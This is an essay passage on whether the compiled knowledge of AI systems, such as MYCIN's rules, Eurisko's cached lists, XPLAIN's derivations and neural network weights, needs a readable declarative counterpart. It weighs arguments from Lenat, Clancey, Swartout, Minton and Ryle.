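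Now suppose the calculator instead stores a table of the 100 sums of two single digits. Spitzer counts the entries as explicit because the calculator consults them. They are also explicit by Kirsh's test, since finding 7 + 5 takes one lookup. But the table contains no statement that the order of the numbers makes no difference. To establish this for single digits, someone would have to compare 45 pairs of entries, such as 7 + 5 with 5 + 7. The general law is therefore only implicit in the table.

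A harder case is a program whose source code nobody can follow, such as a million lines of payroll software whose programmers have all retired. The code is text in a formal language, and a machine can read every line, so it meets Dennett's definition. It is also a retained source, and it matches what the machine runs. A new programmer may be able to find the line that sets a tax rate and change it, but she can't tell what else depends on that line. Running the program may also be quicker than reading it to find out how it treats someone who changes jobs twice in a year. For her, the code is explicit about the tax rate but not about the program's overall behaviour.

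A *weight file* stores the numbers that a network learned in training. Anyone can open it and read, for example, that weight 4,017 is 0.32. In a very simple spam filter with one weight for each word, a positive weight for "lottery" means that the word makes the filter more likely to block a message. In a spam filter with many layers, most weights connect neurons that nobody has interpreted, and the effect of each weight depends on many other weights. The statement "weight 4,017 is 0.32" is still clear, but we can learn almost nothing from it about which messages the filter will block.

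So a weight file is declarative, but only as a description of numbers. It isn't a declarative counterpart to the network's knowledge of spam, because the only general way to apply the numbers to a message is to run the network. Chandler notes a widespread feeling that such weights aren't information "for the system" either, because the system can't judge whether they are true or use them in further reasoning.

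### Who has to be able to read it

Cummins considered another version of the chess program, in which the programmer did write an instruction to bring the queen out early. He argued that even this program doesn't believe it should do so. It runs the instruction, but can't treat it as a claim to reason from or to test against evidence. The file that contains the instruction may be on the same computer, but the interpreter reads it and the chess program doesn't. Similarly, the software that runs a network reads the weight file, while the network receives only its ordinary input.

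A declarative counterpart can be readable by the system, its designers or an outside inspector, but if one of them can use it, the others may not be able to. For example, the comment in Winograd's schedule program was useful only to the program's maintainers, and only other programs can use a compiled formula with millions of parts.

Designers and outside inspectors can also have different declarative counterparts of the same system. Suppose a bank's lending system contains the rule "if v17 is more than 3, refuse". The team that built it understands the rule because they know that v17 is the number of missed payments. A regulator who has the rule but not the list of variables can't tell whether it is reasonable or illegal. A regulator can also have a counterpart that the designers lack, such as a report based on thousands of test applications. The lending system itself can't use that report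 unless somebody builds a way for it to.

Some readers also want to change the system's decisions by editing what they read. The bank can do this by editing a retained source and recompiling it. Editing the regulator's report, however accurate it is, has no effect unless someone also finds and changes the responsible part of the system, or trains the system to match the revised report.

### How much to require

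The *universal requirement* is that every piece of compiled knowledge have a declarative counterpart. The *selective requirement* is that only some pieces have one, chosen by stakes, likelihood of revision or use in meta-reasoning. A company might want a counterpart for how its spam filter treats messages from hospitals, because a mistake there could be serious, and another for how the filter recognises current frauds, because those change every month. If the filter also decides when to pass a message to a person, the company might want a statement of which messages it tends to get wrong. Under the selective requirement, the thousands of other regularities the filter has learned would not need counterparts.

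A weaker demand is that somebody could derive a counterpart when needed, even if none exists in advance. This can apply to all compiled knowledge or only to the selected part. Chandler discusses a related category, "potentially explicit" information, which a system could derive from what it already holds. This isn't quite the same as Dennett's implicit information, because a conclusion may follow logically from what a system holds but take too long to derive.

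How long people can wait for a counterpart to be derived depends on the case. A customer whose invoice has disappeared may accept an explanation next week, but Anderson's lever-pulling system has to determine whether the lever is dangerous before pulling it. The company also has to keep the materials, because if it overwrites last month's weights, it may be unable to work out why the filter blocked a message that month. And somebody has to notice that there is something to ask about. The chess designer could describe the rival program's habit because he had seen its games. If a habit appears only in rare positions, someone looking for something else might find it in an existing counterpart, but nobody will know to derive one.

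All three demands depend on what we accept as a counterpart. If an exact translation of any size counts, anyone who can run the method of Monke and colleagues on a network can satisfy the universal requirement for that network, even if the result is a tree that no one can read. If a self-report counts, a system that always offers a plausible explanation will seem to satisfy the requirement, even when its explanations are made up. If the counterpart must be exact and short enough for a person to understand, nobody knows how to provide one for everything a large language model has learned.

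## The case for keeping a declarative form

The best-known argument for keeping knowledge in declarative form comes from researchers who wanted to make programs faster. Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) proposed that an AI program should monitor its own work and store results it is likely to need again. They wanted this speed in addition to a program that people could understand, interrupt and modify, not in exchange for one. They therefore recommended that programs hold the same knowledge in more than one form. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

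1. Programs sometimes need the speed of compiled knowledge.
2. At other times, a program or its builders need to read or change that knowledge, and compiling it makes this harder.
3. Storage is cheap, while processing time is limited and new knowledge is expensive to acquire.
4. Programs should therefore keep both forms.

For example, a program that stores the facts that dogs are mammals and that mammals are animals can work out that dogs are animals. If the question comes up often, storing the answer as well saves time. *Cognitive Economy* (1979), a longer version of the paper, cites an experiment suggesting that human memory works similarly. People confirmed that a dog is an animal much faster than they confirmed that a dog is a mammal, even though mammals come between dogs and animals in the usual hierarchy.

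The researchers' main example was Eurisko, a program by Lenat that worked with mathematical concepts. Suppose one of its rules needs all the generalizations of "primes". Eurisko first looks for a stored list. If it doesn't find one, it uses the definition of "generalizations" to find the next more general concept, then the one above that, and so on. This produces the list primes, numbers, objects, anything. Eurisko then stores the list, so the next request takes a single lookup. It also keeps the definition, which a person or another part of the program can still read or change.

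### Keeping the two forms in step

Suppose someone adds the concept "integers" between primes and numbers. The definition would now produce a list that includes "integers", but the stored list lacks it. This is drift, and any system that keeps two forms of the same knowledge has to deal with it.

Eurisko could avoid drift by recomputing the list at every request, but then storing it would be pointless. Lenat and his colleagues decided to tolerate some out-of-date results. Eurisko stores each list with a record of when it was computed and how much time and memory that took. In their example, Eurisko computed the list of generalizations during its ninth task, using 54 milliseconds and six units of memory. Each request has its own limits for when Eurisko can reuse a stored list. One request allows reuse if computing a new list would take more than 200 milliseconds or 40 units of memory, or if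 the stored list is less than three tasks old. The list of generalizations takes less time and memory than those limits, so Eurisko would reuse it for this request up to task 11 and compute a new one at task 12.

If the list had taken 300 milliseconds to compute, the same request would have accepted it however old it was. The results that take the most work to check can therefore stay wrong the longest. A programmer can set stricter limits for an important request, but has to know which requests are important.

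Lenat and his colleagues expected definitions to change very rarely, if at all. They compared storing a result to compiling a function, which they thought was clearly worthwhile as long as the function doesn't change too often. That condition limits their argument. Nobody needs a readable version to revise knowledge that never changes, and if knowledge changes all the time, its compiled version is usually out of date. Keeping both versions is most useful for knowledge that a system uses often and that somebody revises occasionally.

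The argument also doesn't establish the universal requirement. Lenat and colleagues claimed only that typical situations call for both forms "intermittently". This could be true of a program with a thousand rules even if its builders only ever needed to read ten of them. *Cognitive Economy* similarly advises that if a program is going to modify some part of itself, the designer should make that part as separate and explicit as possible. This advice doesn't apply to the parts that will stay the same.

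Nobody knows in advance which ten rules will matter, and when storage is plentiful, it is easier to keep everything than to guess. This is a good reason to keep statements that already exist, but a much weaker reason to write statements for knowledge that never had any, because most of the work then lies in producing the statements rather than storing them.

### Revising a rule whose reason is missing

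Lenat and other colleagues gave a more specific argument in 1981, using an example about acid spills. Three rules prescribe lime for three different spills. The rules are readable, but a reader can't tell from them whether lye would work instead. The recorded justifications show that lye can replace lime in two of the rules but not in the third.

For example, suppose the rules cover hydrochloric acid, acetic acid and sulphuric acid. Lime and lye both neutralise all three. With sulphuric acid, lime also forms a compound that barely dissolves, so most of it settles out of the water and a crew can remove it. The compound that lye forms with sulphuric acid stays dissolved. Lye can therefore replace lime for hydrochloric and acetic acids if the crew wanted only to neutralise them, but not for sulphuric acid, because there the crew also wanted to get the product out of the water.

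A maintainer who has only the rules sees the same instruction, to use lime, three times. She might replace lime with lye in all three, which would be a mistake, or in none, which would lose any saving from lye. Otherwise she has to work out the chemistry again, and she would still need to ask whoever wrote the sulphuric acid rule, or find a note from them, to learn whether removing the product mattered.

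Anyone who expects to revise a rule has to keep information that the rule itself does not contain, so a readable version of the rule is not enough. Someone could compile these three rules into a fast program, keep the rules as source, and still be unable to answer the question about lye.

An incomplete justification can also do harm. If the author wrote only "lime neutralises acid" beside the sulphuric acid rule, the maintainer would confidently replace lime with lye, whereas with no note she might have asked a chemist. Notes can go out of date too. If a programmer installs a better calendar function in Winograd's schedule program and forgets to update the comment about 2001, the next reader may spend a day fixing a limit that no longer exists.

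### What MYCIN could not explain

MYCIN was a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to help doctors identify infections and choose antibiotics. It performed well, and it could answer questions about its reasoning in English. When MYCIN asked whether a patient was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection), the doctor could type "why". The program would reply that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, and print the rule it was trying to apply. If the doctor typed "why" again, it would give the next goal up, which was to find out whether the patient had received steroids.

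These answers looked like good teaching material, so William Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules explained surprisingly little. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, traced the problem to knowledge that the rule writers had used but never written down.

Clancey's simplest example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN can apply the rule without the reason, but a student needs the reason to understand the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that soon after joining the project in 1975 he wrote an essay asking why this one rule was so difficult to understand.

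The reason for a rule also matters when someone is deciding whether to break it. Suppose a young child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the best available treatment. A doctor who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth can decide that survival is more important. MYCIN has no basis for making that exception, because its rule includes the age and the drug but not the drug's effect on teeth.

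Clancey also found that the rules contained a plan for making a diagnosis, but in a form that MYCIN couldn't describe. One rule links alcoholism to certain bacteria. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

MYCIN checks the conditions in order, so it establishes that the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial. A doctor would recognise this as moving from a broad category of disease to a narrower one. The rule's author put the condition about age first for a different reason, assuming that children are not alcoholics and that MYCIN therefore shouldn't ask about a child's drinking. The rule doesn't show which conditions order the investigation, which prevent silly questions, and which are medical evidence.

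Some of MYCIN's behavior had no medical reason behind it. When several rules lead to conclusions about the same thing, MYCIN tries them in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. If a student asks why MYCIN considered one hypothesis before another, the true answer may be that somebody entered its rule earlier, and in that case a tutor that gave a medical reason would be making it up.

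Without stated reasons, the rules were hard to change as well as to teach. One MYCIN rule is a table of protein levels in the spinal fluid, with five ranges and a set of numbers for each. A level below 41 supports viral meningitis with a strength of 0.7 and counts against bacterial meningitis with a strength of 0.5. An expert explained to Clancey that an infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production, so a low level suggests a short-term illness and a high level suggests a severe or long-lasting one. Clancey thought a doctor new to MYCIN would need this explanation before changing any of the numbers.

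Clancey and his colleagues later reorganised the rules into a system called NEOMYCIN, which states the diagnostic plan separately from the medical facts. One of its general rules is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease if there are any, and a separate classification records which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. The general rule can then apply to other diseases, and a tutor can teach it directly. But the reorganisation took many hours of consultation with the experts who wrote the original rules, to work out what the conditions in them were for. Recording this when they wrote the rules would probably have taken less work, though Clancey warned that asking experts to classify their own knowledge is a burden too.

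### How much explanation to keep

MYCIN diagnosed infections well without keeping reasons, which is also evidence against keeping them for everything. Clancey didn't think adding the reasons would always improve its diagnoses. A student who works through the whole causal account of a disease in every ordinary case will be slow, and many of the steps can't be checked in the patient. Experts tend to go straight from evidence to a conclusion, and use the causal account when something unusual turns up or to check that a diagnosis makes sense.

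The experts may also never have had the reasons in the form that a tutor needs. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. He concluded that, for the most part, the experts hadn't deliberately combined steps of reasoning, although people often call rules like MYCIN's "compiled", which suggests that they had. The rules had developed through practice with ordinary cases, in which the intermediate steps rarely make a difference. So the project couldn't have solved its problem just by keeping what the experts started with, because somebody had to produce the justifications.

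A justification produced afterwards may be false and still be useful for some purposes. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation. It still works as a memory aid, but it would be a poor guide for revising the rule or applying it to a new kind of infection. In 1993, Clancey wrote that his group had once thought of such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now regarded them as design rationales written after the event, which help people interpret and improve a rule later but don't prove that it is correct.

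Explanations also have no obvious stopping point. The explanation of the tetracycline rule mentions that the drug collects in bone, and a student could ask how. Clancey noted that every step in a causal explanation can in theory be broken into smaller ones, and that this explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. He thought people are satisfied when an explanation connects with something they already understand. For tetracycline, that could be the discoloured teeth, since most people already understand why those are undesirable.

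If the universal requirement covers reasons as well as rules, it needs a limit, because someone could ask for a justification of each recorded reason too. The limit depends on how people will use the explanation. A student needs enough to remember and apply the rule, while a doctor considering an exception needs to know what harm the rule prevents.

### A program that kept its own derivation

People needed the reasons behind MYCIN's rules years after others had written them. William Swartout tried to preserve such reasons by having a computer write a program and record why it wrote each part. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) applied this method to a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses slightly above the useful ones.

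The existing Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at MIT, could translate its own instructions into English. If a patient had too much calcium in the blood, it could report that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, but it couldn't explain why high calcium was a reason to reduce the dose. It also reported record-keeping steps, such as moving a condition from one internal list to another, which would mean nothing to most doctors.

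Programmers can improve this by writing an explanation beside each part of the program and having the computer print it on request. Swartout objected that programmers can change the instructions and the text separately, so the text may no longer describe what the program does. Translating the instructions avoids this problem because the translation always comes from the running program. But the translation can't include a reason that isn't in the instructions.

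XPLAIN starts from two collections of statements. The *domain model* contains medical facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The *domain principles* are general methods. One is that if a condition makes a drug more dangerous, the program should check for that condition and reduce the dose if the patient has it.

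To write the digitalis program, XPLAIN starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals. One of these is to anticipate poisoning. XPLAIN finds the principle about dangerous conditions and searches the medical facts for conditions that fit. It finds high calcium and low potassium, and writes a separate check for each. It keeps dividing goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication. The result is an ordinary program and a tree that shows which goal, principle and facts produced each part of the program.

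When the finished program prompts for a patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why", XPLAIN finds that step in the tree. It can then explain that low potassium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart, that this effect may lead to a dangerous rhythm, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor asks the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

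This reduces drift because the program and its explanation come from the same derivation. When researchers learn something new about digitalis, a programmer can change the medical facts and run XPLAIN again to produce a new program and a new tree. If someone edits the finished program directly instead, the tree will no longer match it. Programmers can also write some parts by hand, but XPLAIN can only translate those parts into English, as the old program did.

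Rebuilding the program also exposed a medical error. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, like high calcium, as something that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. XPLAIN's principle applies only if the effects of the condition and the drug are at least additive, and myxedema didn't meet this test. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should have accounted for myxedema in the part that calculates how quickly the drug leaves the body.

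This is good evidence that writing down reasons can reveal mistakes. It is weaker evidence for keeping the reasons afterwards, because Swartout found the mistake while working out the statements, and a careful programmer might have found it while rewriting the program in some other way. It also shows a gap in what XPLAIN recorded. The test that myxedema failed was one of the constraints on the principle, and XPLAIN could not explain its constraints. A doctor who asked why myxedema wasn't on the list of sensitivities would not have got the answer Swartout found.

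Swartout supported his claim that XPLAIN gave better explanations mainly by comparing its answers with the old program's. The improvement is obvious in his examples, but he had rebuilt only the major portions of the old program and didn't report testing whether doctors made better decisions with the new version.

Producing the statements was most of the work. Swartout had expected automatic programming to be too difficult, so he planned to record the program's development by hand. He changed his mind when he found that explaining the program required nearly all the knowledge needed to write it. He also considered having a system analyse a finished program and recover the principles behind it. He thought this would need just as much medical knowledge and would be harder, because the same instructions could have come from different principles. For example, someone reading only MYCIN's alcoholism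 rule could not tell whether its age condition is there to avoid an unnecessary question or is a medical claim that alcoholism leads to these infections only in adults.

Swartout also suggested a use for statements that no longer match the program. An older version of the digitalis program reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a newer one reduced it gradually as potassium fell. The old method is easier to understand, so a teacher might describe it first and then explain the difference. A doctor who had last used the old version might want to know why the new one recommended a smaller reduction. An out-of-date statement can help in these cases, provided the system records which version is running and the explanation identifies the version it describes.

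### Getting rid of compiled knowledge

Lenat's argument assumes that the fast form is worth having, but because of the utility problem, a compiled rule can cost more time than it saves. Steven Minton studied this problem in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for deciding what to try next. He estimated the value of a rule as

utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking

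Suppose a rule applies in 1 decision out of 100 and saves 500 milliseconds when it does, but checking whether it applies takes 8 milliseconds at every decision. The rule saves an average of 5 milliseconds per decision, which is less than the time spent checking it, so the program would be faster without it. PRODIGY discarded rules when it estimated that checking them took more time than they saved.

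PRODIGY could safely delete rules because it kept the task description from which it had derived them. After deleting a rule, it could still solve the problem by searching, as it had before it learned the rule. If a system keeps only the compiled rule, deleting that rule may remove the ability altogether. The system would have to keep a rule that slows it down or risk failing on the rare case that needs it. Keeping the source can therefore make a system faster, even if no person ever reads it.

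A source makes it safe to delete the compiled form only if it contains everything useful in that form. Soar's learned rules meet this condition if they follow from older rules still in memory. A network converted from a decision tree and then trained on new examples may not meet it, because converting the tree again wouldn't restore what the network learned from those examples. The system also has to be able to find the source. In ACT-R, a fact that a compiled rule has made unnecessary may become too inactive to retrieve, so deleting the rule could leave the system unable to use either.

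A planning program can usually take an extra half second, but a program that controls a chemical plant may not have that time in an emergency. Suppose it has learned a rule for an emergency that occurs once in ten years. By Minton's formula, checking whether the rule applies could easily take more time in total than the rule saves. If working out the answer again would take too long in the emergency, the plant's engineers should keep the rule anyway, because the formula measures average running time and the harm from one slow decision may matter much more.

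Some compiled knowledge is also much harder to recover than a list of generalizations. *Cognitive Economy* describes a progression in which a program replaces slow methods with faster ones. Long, open-ended exploration produces rules of thumb, which shorten later searches. Searching a well-understood problem may lead to a quick method of calculation, and the program can store the results in a table. The program can recalculate a deleted table entry, but it may have no statement from which to derive a deleted rule of thumb. It would then have to repeat the exploration or consult a record of what it tried and what happened.

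Lenat and colleagues thought that records of the whole process could be very useful, especially for generalizing and finding better methods, but pointed out that they take much more space to store than the result. Cheap storage is a much stronger reason to keep one definition from which Eurisko can derive thousands of lists than to keep every dead end from months of exploration.

We can judge the retained source the same way. Unless the system checks the source at every decision, keeping it doesn't slow the system down as an unused rule does, but somebody has to store it and keep it accurate. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely anyone is to need the source and how hard it would be to replace. The note about sulphuric acid is short, and without it a maintainer could easily make a serious mistake, so the spill team should keep it. If the site stops handling acetic acid, the team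 can delete that rule and its justification together.

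## The case against requiring one everywhere

The note about sulphuric acid is for anyone who later wants to change the rule. Nobody has to read it while treating a spill. Someone who wants readable statements everywhere might go further and insist that a system act only on statements it has read. The oldest argument against that demand is that such a system would never do anything.

### A statement before every act

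Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, told the problem as a joke about geometry. Achilles has three statements in his notebook:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to make him accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles asks for D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

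A theorem prover with a list of statements and no code for drawing conclusions would be in the same position. If a programmer adds C to the list, the program still doesn't produce Z. It needs a short routine that adds Q whenever the list contains both P and "if P then Q".

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, extended this to skills in general. He was attacking the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider a rule and then follow it. His argument, which he repeated in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*, runs roughly as follows:

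1. Suppose that to do anything skilfully, a person must first consult a statement of how to do it.
2. People can consult statements well or badly. A chess player may think of the wrong maxim, or think of the right one and misapply it.
3. So to consult the statement skilfully, the person must first consult another statement about how to do that.
4. That statement requires a further one, and so on without end.
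5. Nobody could ever begin to do anything skilfully.

People do begin, so the supposition is false. Ryle compared the situation to a world where everyone hopes to borrow money and no one has any to lend.

In a computer, the regress stops at the processor. The interpreter that runs a program can itself be a text that another interpreter reads, and programmers sometimes stack interpreters this way. But the last one has to run on a processor, which adds two numbers because of how its circuits are arranged, without reading a description of how to add.

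A system needs only one procedure of this kind to escape the regress. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) uses the example of following instructions for using a screwdriver to conclude only that at least some skills must work without guidance. A theorem prover can keep everything it knows about the world as statements, provided that its few rules of inference simply run. The reason to compile anything beyond those rules is therefore speed, not the regress.

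### Whether skill is knowledge of facts

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. Stanley and Williamson (2001) disagree in *Knowing How*. They hold that someone knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. They reply to Ryle's regress argument that only intentional actions require knowledge of how to do them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply follows an argument by Carl Ginet, who also gave the example of someone leaving a room. She turns the knob and pushes, using her knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words. Even if the fact comes to mind, she needn't have called it up on purpose, so she needs no further knowledge of how to call it up.

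The philosopher Brian Weatherson has tried to restart the regress without relying on intentions. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot when reversing has done something intelligent, even if she never decided to remember it. If every intelligent performance requires know-how, and using the right fact at the right moment is such a performance, then using a fact in turn requires know-how. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), objects that a mechanism that automatically applies the right fact only moves the problem, because its success then needs explaining. This seems a fair objection to a theory of what intelligence is, but it is less of a problem for an engineer, who can explain a machine's success by its wiring or training without supposing that it consults anything.

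Stanley and Williamson also have to explain why some people know the relevant fact and still can't perform the task. Rusu (2025) points out in *Practical Modes of Presentation* that someone can know that he should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score. Stanley and Williamson answer that he has to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly, in a form he can act on. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this does not solve the problem, and other critics find the idea obscure. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing a practical mode of presentation to a computer program that breaks a task into steps the system can already perform.

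If Pavese's comparison is right, this dispute has little bearing on whether compiled knowledge needs a readable version. The program in her comparison is useful because the system can run it. Even if philosophers call its contents knowledge of a fact, other processes may be unable to read or revise them. The driver's skill at changing gear could be factual knowledge in Stanley and Williamson's sense even if nobody could write it down.

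### Statements that nobody consults

The regress doesn't rule out statements that describe a procedure but aren't used to carry it out. A processor's manual describes what each instruction does, but the processor doesn't use the manual to execute them. Ryle accepted statements of this kind. He thought that people could extract the principles of fishing, cooking and reasoning once others knew how to do them, and gave Izaak Walton, Mrs Beeton and Aristotle as examples. He even held that we can always explain, in principle if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed.

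He thought such principles were useful mainly for teaching, and called them "banisters for toddlers", but experts need them too. The maintainer who wants to replace lime with lye needs the recorded reason even if she is an experienced chemist, because her skill can't tell her what the rule's author was trying to achieve.

Ryle was right that a statement of a skill doesn't replace the skill. He imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he can't tell which maxim applies. A computer with the text of a chess program doesn't have this problem, because its interpreter can carry out every line. But the text has to be complete, and a maxim such as "protect your queen" leaves out most of what a program needs.

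According to Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, the philosopher Peter Winch drew a stronger lesson from Carroll's story: explicit precepts can never sum up a human activity. If he is right, even a statement that nobody consults would leave something out. Carroll's story doesn't establish this, because statement C leaves out nothing about what follows from A and B. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and a more complete statement wouldn't make him.

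### Too long to read

A statement might exist but be too long to be useful. Suppose a council of 21 members passes a motion if at least 11 vote for it. A *threshold unit*, one of the simplest kinds of artificial neuron, can apply this rule. It receives a 1 for each yes vote and a 0 for each no vote, adds them up, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 11.

Now suppose an inspector wants the rule as a list of groups of members, such that a motion passes if everyone in at least one group votes yes. In logic, this is an OR of ANDs. For a council of three, where two votes are enough, the list is short:

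(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

A council of five needs 10 groups of three, while a council of 21 needs all 352,716 possible groups of 11. At one group per second, the inspector would take about 98 hours to read the list.

No shorter OR of ANDs is correct, even if the groups can also require some members to vote no. When exactly 11 members vote yes, the motion passes, so at least one group on the list must match that vote. If that group didn't require a yes from all 11, one of the members it left out could switch to no and the group would still match, so the list would pass a motion with only ten votes. A group that requires all 11 can't match a vote in which a different set of 11 members votes yes, because at least one of its required members votes no, so each of the 352,716 sets needs its own group.

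A shortened list isn't a good approximation either. The council can vote in 2,097,152 ways, and half of them pass the motion. Each group of 11 covers 1,024 of these, because the other ten members can vote either way. A list of 100 groups would therefore cover fewer than 10% of the votes that pass.

The obvious reply is that the inspector has chosen a bad language. In a language that can express counting, the whole rule is "at least 11 of the 21 inputs are on". Even without numbers, a flow chart can be much shorter than the list. It tests the inputs one at a time and merges branches whenever the totals so far are the same. Until the result is certain, between 0 and 10 inputs have been on and between 0 and 10 have been off, so the chart needs only 11 × 11 = 121 questions. It is an example of the compiled form in which variables are always tested in the same order. Some of the enormous trees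 produced by translating neural networks may also be large partly because of the notation, since their branches never rejoin.

The majority example therefore counts against requiring a readable version in a particular language, but it doesn't show that the unit's knowledge is hard to state.

### When nobody has the right words

We found the short statement easily because we already knew the word "majority". Suppose training had instead produced a unit with 21 different weights, such as 0.83 for one member's vote and 1.27 for another's, and a threshold of 10.4. A language with addition can still state the rule in a line or two by listing the weights. But the inspector would have to do a lot of arithmetic to find out which members can pass a motion together. And in a large network, thousands of units like this feed into each other.

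We learn nothing about the filter by inventing a word for the messages it would block. If we call those messages "glorpy", then "the filter blocks glorpy messages" is short and accurate, but the definition of "glorpy" is as long as the description we were trying to avoid. "Majority" is different because people understood it before they saw the unit, and can also use it for juries and elections.

No language can state every rule briefly. Twenty-one on/off inputs have 2,097,152 combinations, and a rule can give either of two answers for each, so there are 2^2,097,152 possible rules. An alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 2^6,644 different texts of a thousand characters, so almost none of these rules can be stated in a text of that length, whatever the language.

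But a network doesn't learn a rule picked at random from all the possible ones. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can be specified in 320,000 bits, far fewer than the 2,097,152 bits in a full table of answers. Training data also has patterns, and a network that has learned one may have a short description in words that nobody has thought of yet. So the counting argument shows that we can't rely on finding a short statement, but not that a given network has none.

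Until someone finds a short, exact statement of what the network does, anyone who requires one can't use the network. People who want to use it must accept a long translation, an approximation, or an exact statement about only part of its behavior. A partial statement can work well. For example, if all 21 weights are positive, an extra yes vote can never defeat a motion. This is exact and short, and an inspector can check it by looking at the signs of the weights. It leaves out most of what the unit does, but it may be all that a council member worried about her vote needs to know. The selective requirement allows partial statements because it starts with the questions that matter to somebody.

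### Leaving the statement with the designer

Even if a short statement exists, the system may not need it. Suppose a lift has a circuit that stores one bit. The bit turns on when the door closes and off when the door starts to open, and the motor can run only while the bit is on. Does the lift know that its door is closed?

A lift might store no sentences but have a bit that is on only when its door is closed. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, described the usual view at the time, which was that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence that states the fact, or can derive one from other sentences it stores. That view would imply that the lift doesn't know its door is closed, even when the bit is on. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, instead define knowledge by how the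 machine's state corresponds to its surroundings. A machine knows something if it is true in every situation in which the machine could be in its present state, so the lift knows that its door is closed whenever the bit is on.

This kind of knowledge obeys a standard system of logic called S5. Everything the machine knows is true, and it knows everything that follows from what it knows. It also knows whether it knows any given thing. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argues that this seems like far too much for one bit because people read the logic as a description of the machine's inner workings, with formulas leading to more formulas. Some *reactive systems*, which respond quickly to their surroundings, don't work with formulas. The lift "knows" that its door isn't half open simply because a closed door isn't half open.

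On this approach, the designer can use statements without building them into the machine. She can state that a lift's motor must never run while the door is open, design a circuit, and prove that the circuit has this property. The finished lift contains the circuit but not the statement or the proof. An inspector can read both in the designer's office, and keeping them there doesn't slow the lift.

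The proof depends on what the designer assumes about the lift and its surroundings. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) shows that the properties of this kind of knowledge vary in subtle ways with such assumptions. If someone wedges the door sensor, the bit can be on while the door is open. The lift then doesn't know that the door is closed, and nothing in it can detect the difference. A useful specification must therefore state the assumption that the sensor works, so that a mechanic knows to check it.

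The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering around, which connected sensors to motors without a central model of the world. He thought a robot should look at its surroundings again rather than consult an internal description, which could be wrong. His argument is about what the robot should contain. He could still explain in his papers what each layer did, so a declarative description existed outside the robots.

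### Diagnosis without the underlying model

People made a similar argument about medical expert systems, which may be a harder test than circuits and simple robots. Critics complained that these programs used shallow rules linking symptoms to diseases, and would need "deep" knowledge of how the body works to solve hard problems. In *Deep versus Compiled Knowledge Approaches to Diagnostic Problem-Solving*, Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1983) replied that a designer can build everything relevant in the deep knowledge into a structure made for diagnosis. They argued that this structure can then solve all the diagnostic problems in its scope efficiently, generally without going back to the deep knowledge. They used their own medical program, MDX, to indicate what such a structure might look like.

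A car that won't start shows how this could work. The wiring diagram shows that one battery powers both the headlights and the starter motor. From this, a mechanic can derive two rules for when the starter is silent. Dim headlights suggest a problem with the battery, and bright headlights suggest a problem with the starter or its wiring. An apprentice can use these rules without seeing the diagram.

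But if the car's owner has installed a second battery for the headlights, the headlights can be bright when the starter's battery is flat, and the apprentice will blame the starter. The assumption of a single battery isn't stated in the rules, so he has no reason to doubt them. Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, list trouble with novel cases among the usual complaints about shallow systems. Chandrasekaran and Mittal's claim survives this example only because the modified car is outside the scope of the rules, and someone still has to recognise when that is so.

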